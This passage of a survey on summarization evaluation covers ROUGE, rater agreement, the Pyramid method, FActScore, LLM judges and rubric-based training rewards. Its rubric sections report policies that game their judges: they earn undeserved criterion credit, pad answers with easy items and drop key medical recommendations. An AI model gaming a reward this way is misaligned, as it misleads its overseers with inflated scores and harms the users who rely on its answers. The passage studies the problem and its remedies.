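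Two of the three summarizers, BRIO and T0, had trained on the reference summaries in the standard news datasets, which are bullet points or opening sentences. T0 also follows written instructions. The third was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but, as far as the researchers knew, not to imitate those references. The table gives the percentage of articles on which a majority of raters chose each system's summary as the best, with ROUGE-L scores from older articles in the matching datasets.

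| System | Best on CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Best on BBC | ROUGE-L, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |

People liked GPT-3's summaries best on both news sources, but GPT-3 had the lowest ROUGE scores on both. On BBC articles, the ROUGE ranking of the three systems was the reverse of the human ranking. Length may explain some of the preference, because GPT-3's one-sentence BBC summaries averaged about 28 words, compared with 20 for the other two systems. But GPT-3's 20-point ROUGE deficit is far too large for a few extra words to explain. ROUGE measured how closely each system imitated the references, which raters had no reason to care about.

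The reference summaries were themselves flawed. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate references alongside summaries from ten language models and two older systems. The workers judged only 37 percent of the BBC references faithful to the article, compared with 97 percent of the summaries from an instruction-trained GPT-3. For CNN/Daily Mail, the figures were 84 and 99 percent. These raters were crowd workers too, but the experts in SummEval also rated the CNN/Daily Mail references poorly, giving them 3.26 for coherence, compared with 4.16 for the lead-3 baseline.

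Weak references explain part of ROUGE's failure. On the BBC articles, system rankings by ROUGE-L and by faithfulness had a correlation of −0.27. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the references with summaries by paid freelance writers, the correlation became clearly positive.

They then compared the freelancers' summaries with GPT-3's directly, keeping both at about 50 words. Six raters judged the same 100 pairs. Overall they liked the two equally, but their agreement on this question was hardly better than chance (alpha = 0.07). Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since the same raters reached 0.32 when asked which summary contained more facts. Each rater also consistently leaned toward either the freelancers or the model. One rater, who had written summaries for the study in a free, paraphrasing style, preferred the model's summaries 57 percent of the time, even though they copied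 much more.

The even split therefore doesn't mean that most people found the summaries equally good. Training a policy on the pooled choices would optimize it for an average preference that may not match any individual rater's. Zhang and colleagues suggest evaluating summaries in particular applications, where users' needs are clearer and raters have less freedom to apply their own priorities. Goyal's raters also disagreed. All three agreed that GPT-3 was best for fewer than 30 percent of the articles, and at least one voted for the runner-up on more than 60 percent.

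### Summaries too long to check

News articles are short enough to reread, but in *LONGEVAL* (2023), Krishna, Bransom and colleagues looked at longer material, including science fiction stories of about 5,000 words with summaries of more than 200 words. They surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73 percent included no human evaluation of such summaries. Only one used an extrinsic evaluation, which tests how well a summary helps someone do a task.

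The papers that did use human raters usually had them score the whole summary at once. Krishna and colleagues compared this with a finer-grained method for rating faithfulness, which split each summary at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. Three raters with relevant experience marked whether the source supported each piece, and each rater's score for a summary was the share of pieces they marked as supported. The table gives the average standard deviation of the raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

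| Material | Whole summary | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The two methods ranked the systems in the same order, but the finer one gave more precise estimates from the same number of summaries and showed where the errors were. When each rater judged only a different random half of the pieces to save work, the resulting ranking of summaries still had a correlation of 0.89 with the full one. Pointing raters to source passages that might support a claim helped only when the summary was mostly correct and close to the source's wording.

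The smaller spread is weaker evidence of better judgment than it looks, because an average of many small judgments varies less than one large judgment, even if the small ones are worthless. Suppose three raters don't read the source and each guesses independently on every clause of a 20-clause summary, with a 90 percent chance of marking it as supported. The standard deviation of their scores would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or about 6.7 points, nearly the same as for the science fiction stories. For the stories, the two protocols also used different raters and scales. The practical advantages are real, but only a comparison with known errors could show that the raters became more accurate.

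### How OpenAI supervised its labelers

Ziegler's labelers had rewarded copying, and Stiennon and colleagues designed their procedure to prevent a similar mismatch. They compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few hired labelers before writing instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities in rough order of importance, from how well a summary represents the post to whether it keeps the post's style.

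New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. Immediately after some comparisons, they were shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers who were too slow or agreed too little with the researchers did not continue.

In the main task, a labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. Someone who already knows the story can fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing, so this order exposed ambiguities that would trouble a reader who had only the summary. This step of the procedure comes closest to testing usefulness. The labeler then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were in the choice.

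Comparing two summaries avoids the problem that one rater's 4 may be another's 3, but it doesn't show whether both summaries are bad. For some evaluations, the researchers therefore also collected scores from 1 to 7, with written descriptions of what a 1, a 4 and a 7 meant. A summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could get at most 5 for accuracy.

Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10 to 20 percent of each person's work came from a pool that other labelers also judged. The researchers used these shared comparisons to measure agreement and to show labelers where they had differed from others. They also judged some pairs themselves, held office hours and dismissed the weakest labelers. To detect gradual changes in standards, they kept including comparisons between the reference summaries and those of one imitation model. The rate at which labelers preferred the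 references stayed about the same over time.

The agreement rates of 77 percent between labelers and researchers and 73 percent among researchers come from pairs of summaries written by a single imitation model, excluding pairs on which anyone was indifferent. Labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65 percent for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85 percent for the best labelers on the easiest. After discussing comparisons, researchers agreed with each other on about 95 percent of them. As in SummEval, discussion removed much of the disagreement, but it is unclear from this figure how often people had found an error and how often they had merely given way.

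### Random errors and shared bias

In the data used to train the reward model, two labelers chose the same summary 72 percent of the time. A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose every pair has a better summary, and each labeler finds it with probability p, making errors independently of the others. Two labelers then agree with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)²

and an agreement rate of 0.72 gives a p of about 0.83. If three labelers vote, the majority is right with probability

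3p² − 2p³

or about 0.92. Against a researcher who is also right 83 percent of the time, the majority vote should agree on 78 percent of pairs. When Stiennon and colleagues pooled three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent, very close to the prediction. The match is surely partly luck, since real pairs vary in difficulty, but it suggests that much of the disagreement was random.

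The same calculation gives the highest score a reward model can reach. If a test set has one label per pair and 17 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model will score 83 percent. This is higher than the 72 percent rate at which labelers agree with each other, because the perfect model makes no errors of its own. On news summaries, the larger reward model agreed with labelers 66.5 percent of the time and labelers agreed with each other 66.9 percent of the time, so the model was about as good as one labeler. By the same formula, a perfect judge would have matched about 79 percent of those labels.

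Random errors do limited harm in training because a reward model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons, so mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel out. This is why Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair instead of three labels per pair on a third as many pairs. They also found that removing uncertain labels, or labels from people who agreed less with other labelers, generally did not make the reward model more accurate.

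Pooling labels from more raters doesn't remove a bias they share. If two summaries are equally good but each labeler has a 60 percent chance of choosing the longer one, a majority of three will choose it 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. Pooling makes the label more consistent and the bias harder to see. The same would happen with raters who trust confident prose. Raters can therefore agree closely and still be badly mistaken, and more labels from the same group won't expose the mistake.

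Training labelers to match researchers can't remove biases that the researchers also have. Stiennon and colleagues accept this limit. They think researchers' choices are a reasonable standard for short summaries, but not for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. For those tasks, they want people affected by the model to help define good behavior and do some of the labeling.

### Language models as raters

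A language model can read a long source in full without tiring or rushing, for a fraction of a rater's wage. Researchers still disagree about whether its ratings can replace human ones. Gehrmann cites Calderon and colleagues (2025) among the work that reports good results, but also cites Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), who compared models with people on 20 tasks, as reporting low correlations on summaries.

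Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test to decide such cases. It leaves out one human rater at a time and compares how well the model and the omitted person agree with the remaining raters. If the model does at least about as well for enough of the raters, using it in place of a person is justified. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, which no human rater would meet either. But a model can pass by sharing the group's bias, so a pass is reassuring only if the raters are good. A model that noticed the false statements might well have failed if SummEval's crowd workers had been the group.

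Models also have biases. When judging whether summaries were faithful, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other much more often than human annotators did. Gehrmann infers that the models relied on similar features of the text. If so, adding a second model to the panel provides little independent information.

Prompt wording can matter as much as the choice of model. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, using expert judgments as labels. With a standard prompt, an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, recognized all of the sound proposals but only 5.4 percent of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognized 74.4 percent of the sound proposals and 55.6 percent of the unsound ones. Averaging a hundred answers to the standard prompt would have changed its results very little.

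*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had AI safety researchers score model-written proposals for experiments, which even experts find difficult to judge. Four researchers scored each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was only 53 percent before discussion and 68 percent after, with the second figure counting only judgments that researchers felt strongly about. Agreement was measured between researchers in different pairs, who had not talked to each other, so the gain can't come simply from giving way to a partner. This makes it better evidence that discussion helps than the rise in SummEval, although it also includes the effect of selecting confident judgments. Some of the initial disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal.

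The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Humans agreed with the labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60 percent, and almost all models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each result is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on this benchmark, so progress on other tasks had evidently not carried over.

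At least some of the models' errors look systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. That is fewer than expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on pairs that share a question, models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers it. The sample is tiny, but if such a judge supplied the reward, a policy would learn to exploit a fixed preference of this kind.

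### Practices that carried over

The methods that made human ratings of summaries more dependable also work for reward-model data. SummEval, OpenAI's labeling and, for a very different task, TASTE used written criteria, trained raters, shared items and a second look at disagreements. Reward-model developers also preferred comparisons to scores and collected many more labels, which reduces random error.

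Later work did not adopt the practice of testing whether a text helps its reader, mainly because summarization researchers had rarely done it themselves. LLM judges make the lack of such tests easier to ignore, since they supply unlimited ratings of the kind that was already plentiful. A developer with a fixed budget would do better to have models or ordinary labelers make most of the comparisons, and to pay experts to check a small sample of the trained policy's outputs against their sources.

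## Splitting quality into small checkable items

To rate a whole summary, a rater must decide what matters, check the summary against the source and combine the results into one judgment. Raters can differ at every step. Researchers can instead ask many narrow questions, such as whether the summary mentions a particular fact, and combine the answers with a formula.

### The Pyramid method

In the first DUC evaluations, judges looked for small units taken from a single reference summary. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed drawing these units from several references. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes the mature version.

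Annotators read several human summaries of the same articles and look for information that recurs, whatever the wording. Each piece of information becomes a content unit, no longer than a clause, and its weight is the number of summaries that contain it. For example, six people summarized articles about José Ignacio López, an executive who left General Motors for Volkswagen. All six mentioned the move, so that unit has a weight of 6. Three gave its date, which has a weight of 3. Sorted by weight, the units form a pyramid, with the few that every writer included at the top and the many that only one writer included at the base.

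The score of a new summary is

score = (total weight of its units) / (largest total weight possible with that number of units)

Suppose four people summarize an invented news story about a bridge, and annotators find five units:

| Content unit | References that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed on Monday | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Inspectors found cracks | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Repairs will take six months | 1, 4 | 2 |
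| Ferries will carry commuters | 2, 3 | 2 |
| The bridge opened in 1931 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose a system writes, "The bridge shut on Monday, and commuters will travel by ferry." This sentence contains two units, with weights of 4 and 2, for a total of 6. The highest possible total for two units is 4 + 3 = 7, so the score is 6/7, or 0.86. The system gets full credit for "shut" even if every reference used "closed".

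This score doesn't penalize a summary for being short, so Nenkova and colleagues also define a version that divides by the highest total possible with the average number of units in a reference, which is three here. That total is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, and the score falls to 0.67. A summary could reach 9 by adding either the repairs or the ferries to the closure and the cracks. Two summaries with different content can therefore both get the top score, which can't happen when they are compared with a single reference.

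Now suppose the system adds that a truck crash damaged the bridge, which is false. No reference contains this claim, so its weight is zero. The first score drops to 6/9 because the summary now has three units, and the second score doesn't change. A true detail missing from the references would have had the same effect, so the method doesn't detect errors. Its designers left readability to a separate evaluation.

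Scoring summaries this way also requires several reference summaries. Nenkova and colleagues found that with only one, the same summary could score anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on whose reference they used. When two summaries clearly differed in content, using a single reference put them in the wrong order 8 percent of the time. With four references this practically never happened, at least on the three sets of articles in the study.

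This method takes a lot of work. In 2005, DUC participants and volunteers applied it to 27 summaries on each of 20 topics. The pyramids that two people annotated independently had 88 to 171 units, and an annotator had to look for each unit in every 250-word summary. Agreement between annotators was moderate (alpha of 0.49 to 0.68), though they were untrained and short of time.

The annotators' extra work gave no clear advantage over ROUGE in ranking systems. The second version of the score correlated at 0.81 and 0.90 with the responsiveness ratings of two NIST assessors, while ROUGE-2 correlated at 0.92 and 0.88. But the annotation also produced a list of the important facts that each summary had left out, which ROUGE can't supply.

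### Simpler units and higher agreement

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) simplified the method in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* to build RoSE, a benchmark with about 22,000 annotations of summaries from 28 systems. They split each reference summary into atomic content units, each stating one fact with as little context as possible. Crowd workers then marked which units each system's summary contained. The score is the share of units present, with an optional penalty for summaries longer than the reference.

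Workers agreed on individual units with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. When workers from the same pool rated from 1 to 5 how well a summary covered its article, their alpha was only 0.22. Averaging many judgments gives stable scores, which may be the only reason Krishna and colleagues' piece-by-piece ratings varied less, but it can't explain agreement on single units. A narrow question is easier to answer consistently, though not necessarily correctly.

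RoSE also provides some of the best evidence of what overall ratings reflect. Workers rated some summaries without seeing the article, so they could judge only whether they liked the text. Across 12 systems, these ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the ratings workers gave after seeing the article. Both also correlated with summary length, at 0.83 and 0.88. In a follow-up with four workers, how much a worker liked a summary without seeing its article predicted that worker's later rating better than other people's ratings did.

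The next table compares four systems on 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. BART is an older summarizer trained on news.

| Summary | Rating without article (1–5) | Rating with article (1–5) | Share of content units present |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 0.295 |
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 0.268 |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – |

GPT-3 came first in both ratings and last on content units. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback may be fitting preferences that have little to do with the article. But the content-unit score shares a weakness with ROUGE. It defines important content by one set of bullet points, and people rated those bullet points lowest of all.

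The simplification brought back the problem that the Pyramid method had solved. Pyramid weights come from several writers who independently decided what was important. RoSE uses one reference per article and gives every unit the same weight, so a trivial detail in the reference counts as much as the main event. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) presents a system that automates both steps, with one model to write the units and another to check them. However, the system learns from RoSE's annotations.

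### Checking a text claim by claim

The Pyramid method and RoSE look for the reference's facts in the summary, so they measure coverage. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead splits the machine's text into atomic facts, looks up each one in a trusted source, and reports the share that the source supports.

FActScore split model-written biographies of 183 people into short facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on the model. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5 percent of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3 percent from ChatGPT and 71.5 percent from Perplexity, which could search the web. These models are long out of date, but the argument for small units still applies. About 40 percent of ChatGPT's multi-fact sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on the sentence would have hidden either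 the error or the correct part. Two annotators checking the same text agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the facts.

Checking a biography by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues built an automatic checker with an error of less than 2 percent. They used it on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

Like any score that ignores coverage, FActScore favors texts with few claims. It also excludes prompts that the model declines to answer, which for ChatGPT were 14 percent of the total. Every fact has the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

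A text can be false as a whole even if every fact in it is true. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked a Llama model for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of a football coach with the same name. Wikipedia supports each statement separately, so the text scores 100 percent even though it combines two men into one.

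Chiang and Lee fix the score by grouping the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, then checking the whole group against one person's page. This lowered the scores of two open models by 8 to 16 percent on names that several people share. Chiang and Lee chose such names on purpose, so the error is presumably much rarer on ordinary topics. But on any topic, checking each statement separately can't detect a false connection between true statements. Zhang, Wan and Bansal found the same kind of false connection in summaries made of copied sentences.

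### Rubrics as training rewards

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for scoring an output item by item. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the total score to train a policy. Its items can require a calculation, an explanation or a warning, as well as facts from a reference.

Training works as follows. For each prompt, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall (an error to avoid). The policy writes 16 answers. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted average

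reward = Σ (weight × mark) / Σ weight

Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts.

One training question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The two essential items in its rubric are using the right formula and recommending about 150 units. Three important items cover the steps of the calculation, the patient's data and the reason for giving only part of the calculated amount. The rubric also has an optional item for commenting on a test result and a pitfall item about the danger of overcorrecting. An answer that does everything except state the dose fails to answer the question but still gets 4.3 out of a total weight of 5.3, or 0.81.

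Gunjal and colleagues also tried a second way of combining the items. The judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. This usually worked better than the weighted average. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested the model on 1,000 others:

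| What the judge had when rating answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A rubric helped, even when a model wrote it without a reference answer. However, HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge would also have appeared to improve. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its multiple-choice science questions have an answer key. In a separate experiment on that benchmark, training with rubrics beat training on unaided ratings by up to 7 percent in relative terms, compared with up to 31 percent on HealthBench. Some of the improvement is therefore real, but the 31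 percent figure is less trustworthy.

Whoever writes the items decides what counts as quality. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question. Removing the pitfall items, which describe mistakes a model might make, left the score unchanged at 37.2 percent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfall items are hard to write because the writer has to guess which mistakes a model will make.

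### Are items harder to exploit than an overall score?

Small items should be harder to exploit than an overall impression, because a judge can check each one and is less swayed by confident prose. For this reason, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends objective items that each deal with a single point. But in its early experiments, some policies wrote an overview of the answer they were supposed to give instead of the answer itself.

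In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, tested the idea directly. They trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a much more accurate one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies then marked the same answers on the same criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three stronger models rejected.

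With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. By the end of training, most of the policy's new gains were therefore credit it didn't deserve. With the better judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent. Gunjal and colleagues had used the weak judge a year earlier, which is another reason to discount their HealthBench figures.

The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge passed an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer had not stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. For example, a lenient judge might pass the item on the patient's data when the answer gives only the patient's weight. Both judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

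A second problem remained even with a better judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the untrained one on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

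The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 percent to being correct or leaving something out. The things a good answer should contain are easy to list, but it is nearly impossible to list every way an answer can go wrong. So the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

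The judges without rubrics are proxies too, and they may dislike long answers more than patients would. But a general dislike of length wouldn't explain why they found more factual errors. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one policy in each condition.

### When cheap items pay for a missing one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to the weighted average, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important item by satisfying several easy ones. In medical advice, for example, a reminder to drink water may earn as much as the decision to send someone to hospital, but the policy can produce the reminder far more reliably.

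Before any training, the researchers confirmed the incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculating the rewards. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about the size of the change from a harmless paraphrase.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model and scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score under criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score under separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an urgent referral clearly.

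| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the weighted average | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted average raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters in reply to the one-sentence prompt "My baby has a fever" and failed both physician criteria for the case. Shortening the answers by 42 percent left appropriateness unchanged, so length was not the main cause of the drop. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric dataset, without reinforcement learning, did no harm. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

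The remedy is to put related criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. In the bicarbonate example, the formula, the dose, the reason for a partial correction and the warning could form one group with a weight of 3.6. An answer that omits the dose would lose credit for the whole group and score 0.32 (1.7/5.3) instead of 0.81.

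Grouping helped, but appropriateness stayed far below its starting level. Part of that drop may be an acceptable trade, since the untrained model often scored well by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the coverage criteria required. The most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found was that judges accepted a compound criterion when only part of it was met, and a group is a large compound criterion. Grouping therefore prevents some of the trading between items that a policy can do when each item covers a single point, but it also makes the items harder to judge.

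In a control from the same experiment, the judge scored the whole checklist at once. This recovered nearly 40 percent of the lost appropriateness, slightly more than grouping the unaltered criteria did. Gunjal and colleagues also got better results from a single rating. Together, these findings suggest that checklist items are most useful for telling a judge what to look for. Adding up separate marks seems riskier, although the sum makes a rubric reward easy to inspect.

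The damage varies by task. In writing and dialogue, two judges without rubrics both preferred the trained policy. In science, one of them preferred the untrained model in about 90 percent of comparisons and the other in about 1 percent, so these results don't show whether training helped.

### Repairs under way

Most other remedies change the rubric or make it harder to learn. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy trains on a changing list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects before training starts. Revising the rubric during training can add criteria for pitfalls that nobody foresaw, but dropout can't add a missing criterion.

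Developers can also try to detect the problem in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give a judge known biases to see when a policy starts to exploit them and to test whether a detector catches this. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They measure how closely the policy's normal behavior resembles its behavior when given the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this resemblance peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The signal can't show that the rubric is incomplete, because it treats the rubric as the goal.

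Developers can rely less on rubrics when some questions have definite answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining answer keys for closed questions with rubrics for open ones gave better results than using either alone.

### An old method without its safeguards

The designers of rubric rewards seem to have rediscovered content units. RoSE and FActScore both credit the Pyramid method, but neither Gunjal and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues cite it. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method for guiding training with a fixed list of general principles.

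Rubric designers could have borrowed more from summarization evaluation than its small units. Nenkova and colleagues weighted each unit by how many people had independently included it in their summaries, whereas a rubric's weights usually come from one language model reading one answer. NIST also set a word limit and scored readability separately, which kept systems from winning just by adding more material. Fixed lengths and weights based on several expert answers would be cheap to try in rubric training, though they wouldn't stop a policy from exploiting an unreliable judge.

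Splitting quality into small items still made judgments more consistent and faults easier to locate when the method moved from summarization evaluation to rubric rewards. But the resulting scores were still not safe to optimize, and in medicine, training on them sometimes made answers worse than no training at all. A developer who trains on a rubric therefore still needs people, or at least strong judges, to compare whole answers without seeing the rubric.

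## Testing whether an evaluator can be trusted

ROUGE, rubrics and reward models all stand in for human judges, and meta-evaluation measures how well they agree with trusted human judgments. Researchers gather a fixed set of outputs, called the audit distribution, and compare the evaluator's scores with people's ratings. The result depends on which outputs they chose and on whether they compared average scores or scores for single texts, so an evaluator can pass the test and still be useless for a particular job.

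### Ranking systems and ranking outputs

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) describes the two usual ways to calculate how well a metric agrees with human ratings. For system-level agreement, researchers average each system's metric scores and human ratings over all documents, then correlate the two sets of averages. For output-level agreement, they correlate metric scores with human ratings among the summaries of each document, then average the correlations.

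The correlation is often Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 when half the pairs agree and −1 for reversed rankings.

In this invented example, three systems summarize three documents. Each cell gives the human rating out of 5, then the metric's score out of 100.

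| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 / 40 | 5 / 40 | 3 / 70 | 4 / 50 |
| System B | 3 / 45 | 4 / 45 | 2 / 45 | 3 / 45 |
| System C | 2 / 50 | 3 / 50 | 1 / 20 | 2 / 40 |

Averaged across the three documents, the human scores and the metric's scores both rank A above B and B above C, so the system-level τ is 1. But the metric reverses the human ranking on documents 1 and 2. It matches the human ranking only on document 3, where the gaps between scores are large enough to decide the averages. The output-level τ is the mean of the three per-document values, (−1 − 1 + 1)/3, or −0.33.

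This metric would be fine for a leaderboard, which only has to rank systems, but harmful in training, because best-of-N and reinforcement learning both depend on comparing outputs for the same input. A developer who used it to pick the best of the three summaries for each document would choose C's summary twice and A's once, for an average human rating of 2.67, compared with 3 for picking at random.

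### Old ratings and newer summaries

In 2019, researchers were still choosing between metrics using ratings from TAC 2008 and 2009, though the best systems of those years had since become baselines. The ratings also gave little reason to prefer one metric to another. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) calculated the output-level τ between each of five metrics and the assessors' overall ratings, and all five values fell between 0.35 and 0.40.

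Peyrard tested whether these metrics still behave alike on better summaries. Nobody had rated such summaries, so the study compared the metrics with each other. For each metric, a search program repeatedly recombined sentences from the source articles and kept the combinations that scored highest. Peyrard then selected the summaries that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric, about 100 per topic. The table gives τ for some pairs of metrics. JS-2 compares how often each word pair occurs in two texts, and S3 is a metric trained on human content scores.

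| Metrics compared | Summaries rated in 2008 and 2009 | High-scoring summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 and S3 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| JS-2 and S3 | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.53 | −0.19 |

Metrics that agreed on mediocre summaries mostly disagreed on good ones, so at least some must have been wrong about the good ones. Without human ratings, nobody could tell which. The selection rule probably exaggerated the drop in agreement. It kept summaries built to score well on ROUGE-2 even if they scored low on every other metric, which by itself weakens the correlations.

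A year later, in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) argued that metrics disagree whenever the summaries are close in quality, whether they are all good or all bad. They took summaries from Peyrard's collection and divided them into thirds by their average score across metrics. The τ between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore was 0.66 over the whole range but only 0.24 in the bottom third, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 at the top. CNN/Daily Mail showed the same pattern.

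Peyrard anticipated this objection, noting that the high-scoring summaries covered about as wide a range of scores as the rated ones (38 percent of the full range against 35). But Bhandari and colleagues have better evidence, because they compared thirds of equal width and found that metrics agreed no better in the bottom third than in the top. In the top third, they found a τ of 0.49 between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, where Peyrard had found a negative value. Part of the difference may be that Bhandari and colleagues averaged only the statistically significant correlations.

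The correction doesn't help developers much, because they nearly always compare systems of similar quality. Both papers ended with a call for new human ratings, and Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) supplied some in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*. They used summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles from 25 recent systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive. Crowd workers marked which content units from the reference each summary contained.

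The order of the metrics changed on the new summaries. MoverScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meanings of words, and JS-2 had been the best metrics on the TAC data, but on the new extractive summaries both had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the human scores at the system level. ROUGE-2, which had done worse on TAC, was the best metric for the new systems as a whole. On extractive summaries, most metrics also ranked single summaries better than systems, the opposite of the usual finding.

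ROUGE's success here is less impressive than it sounds because, as in Lin's original tests, the human scores measured only how much of a reference's content a summary included, which is what ROUGE approximates. It is safer to conclude that a metric's rank in one meta-evaluation is a poor predictor of its rank in another with different systems, documents or rating methods.

### How uncertain the correlations are

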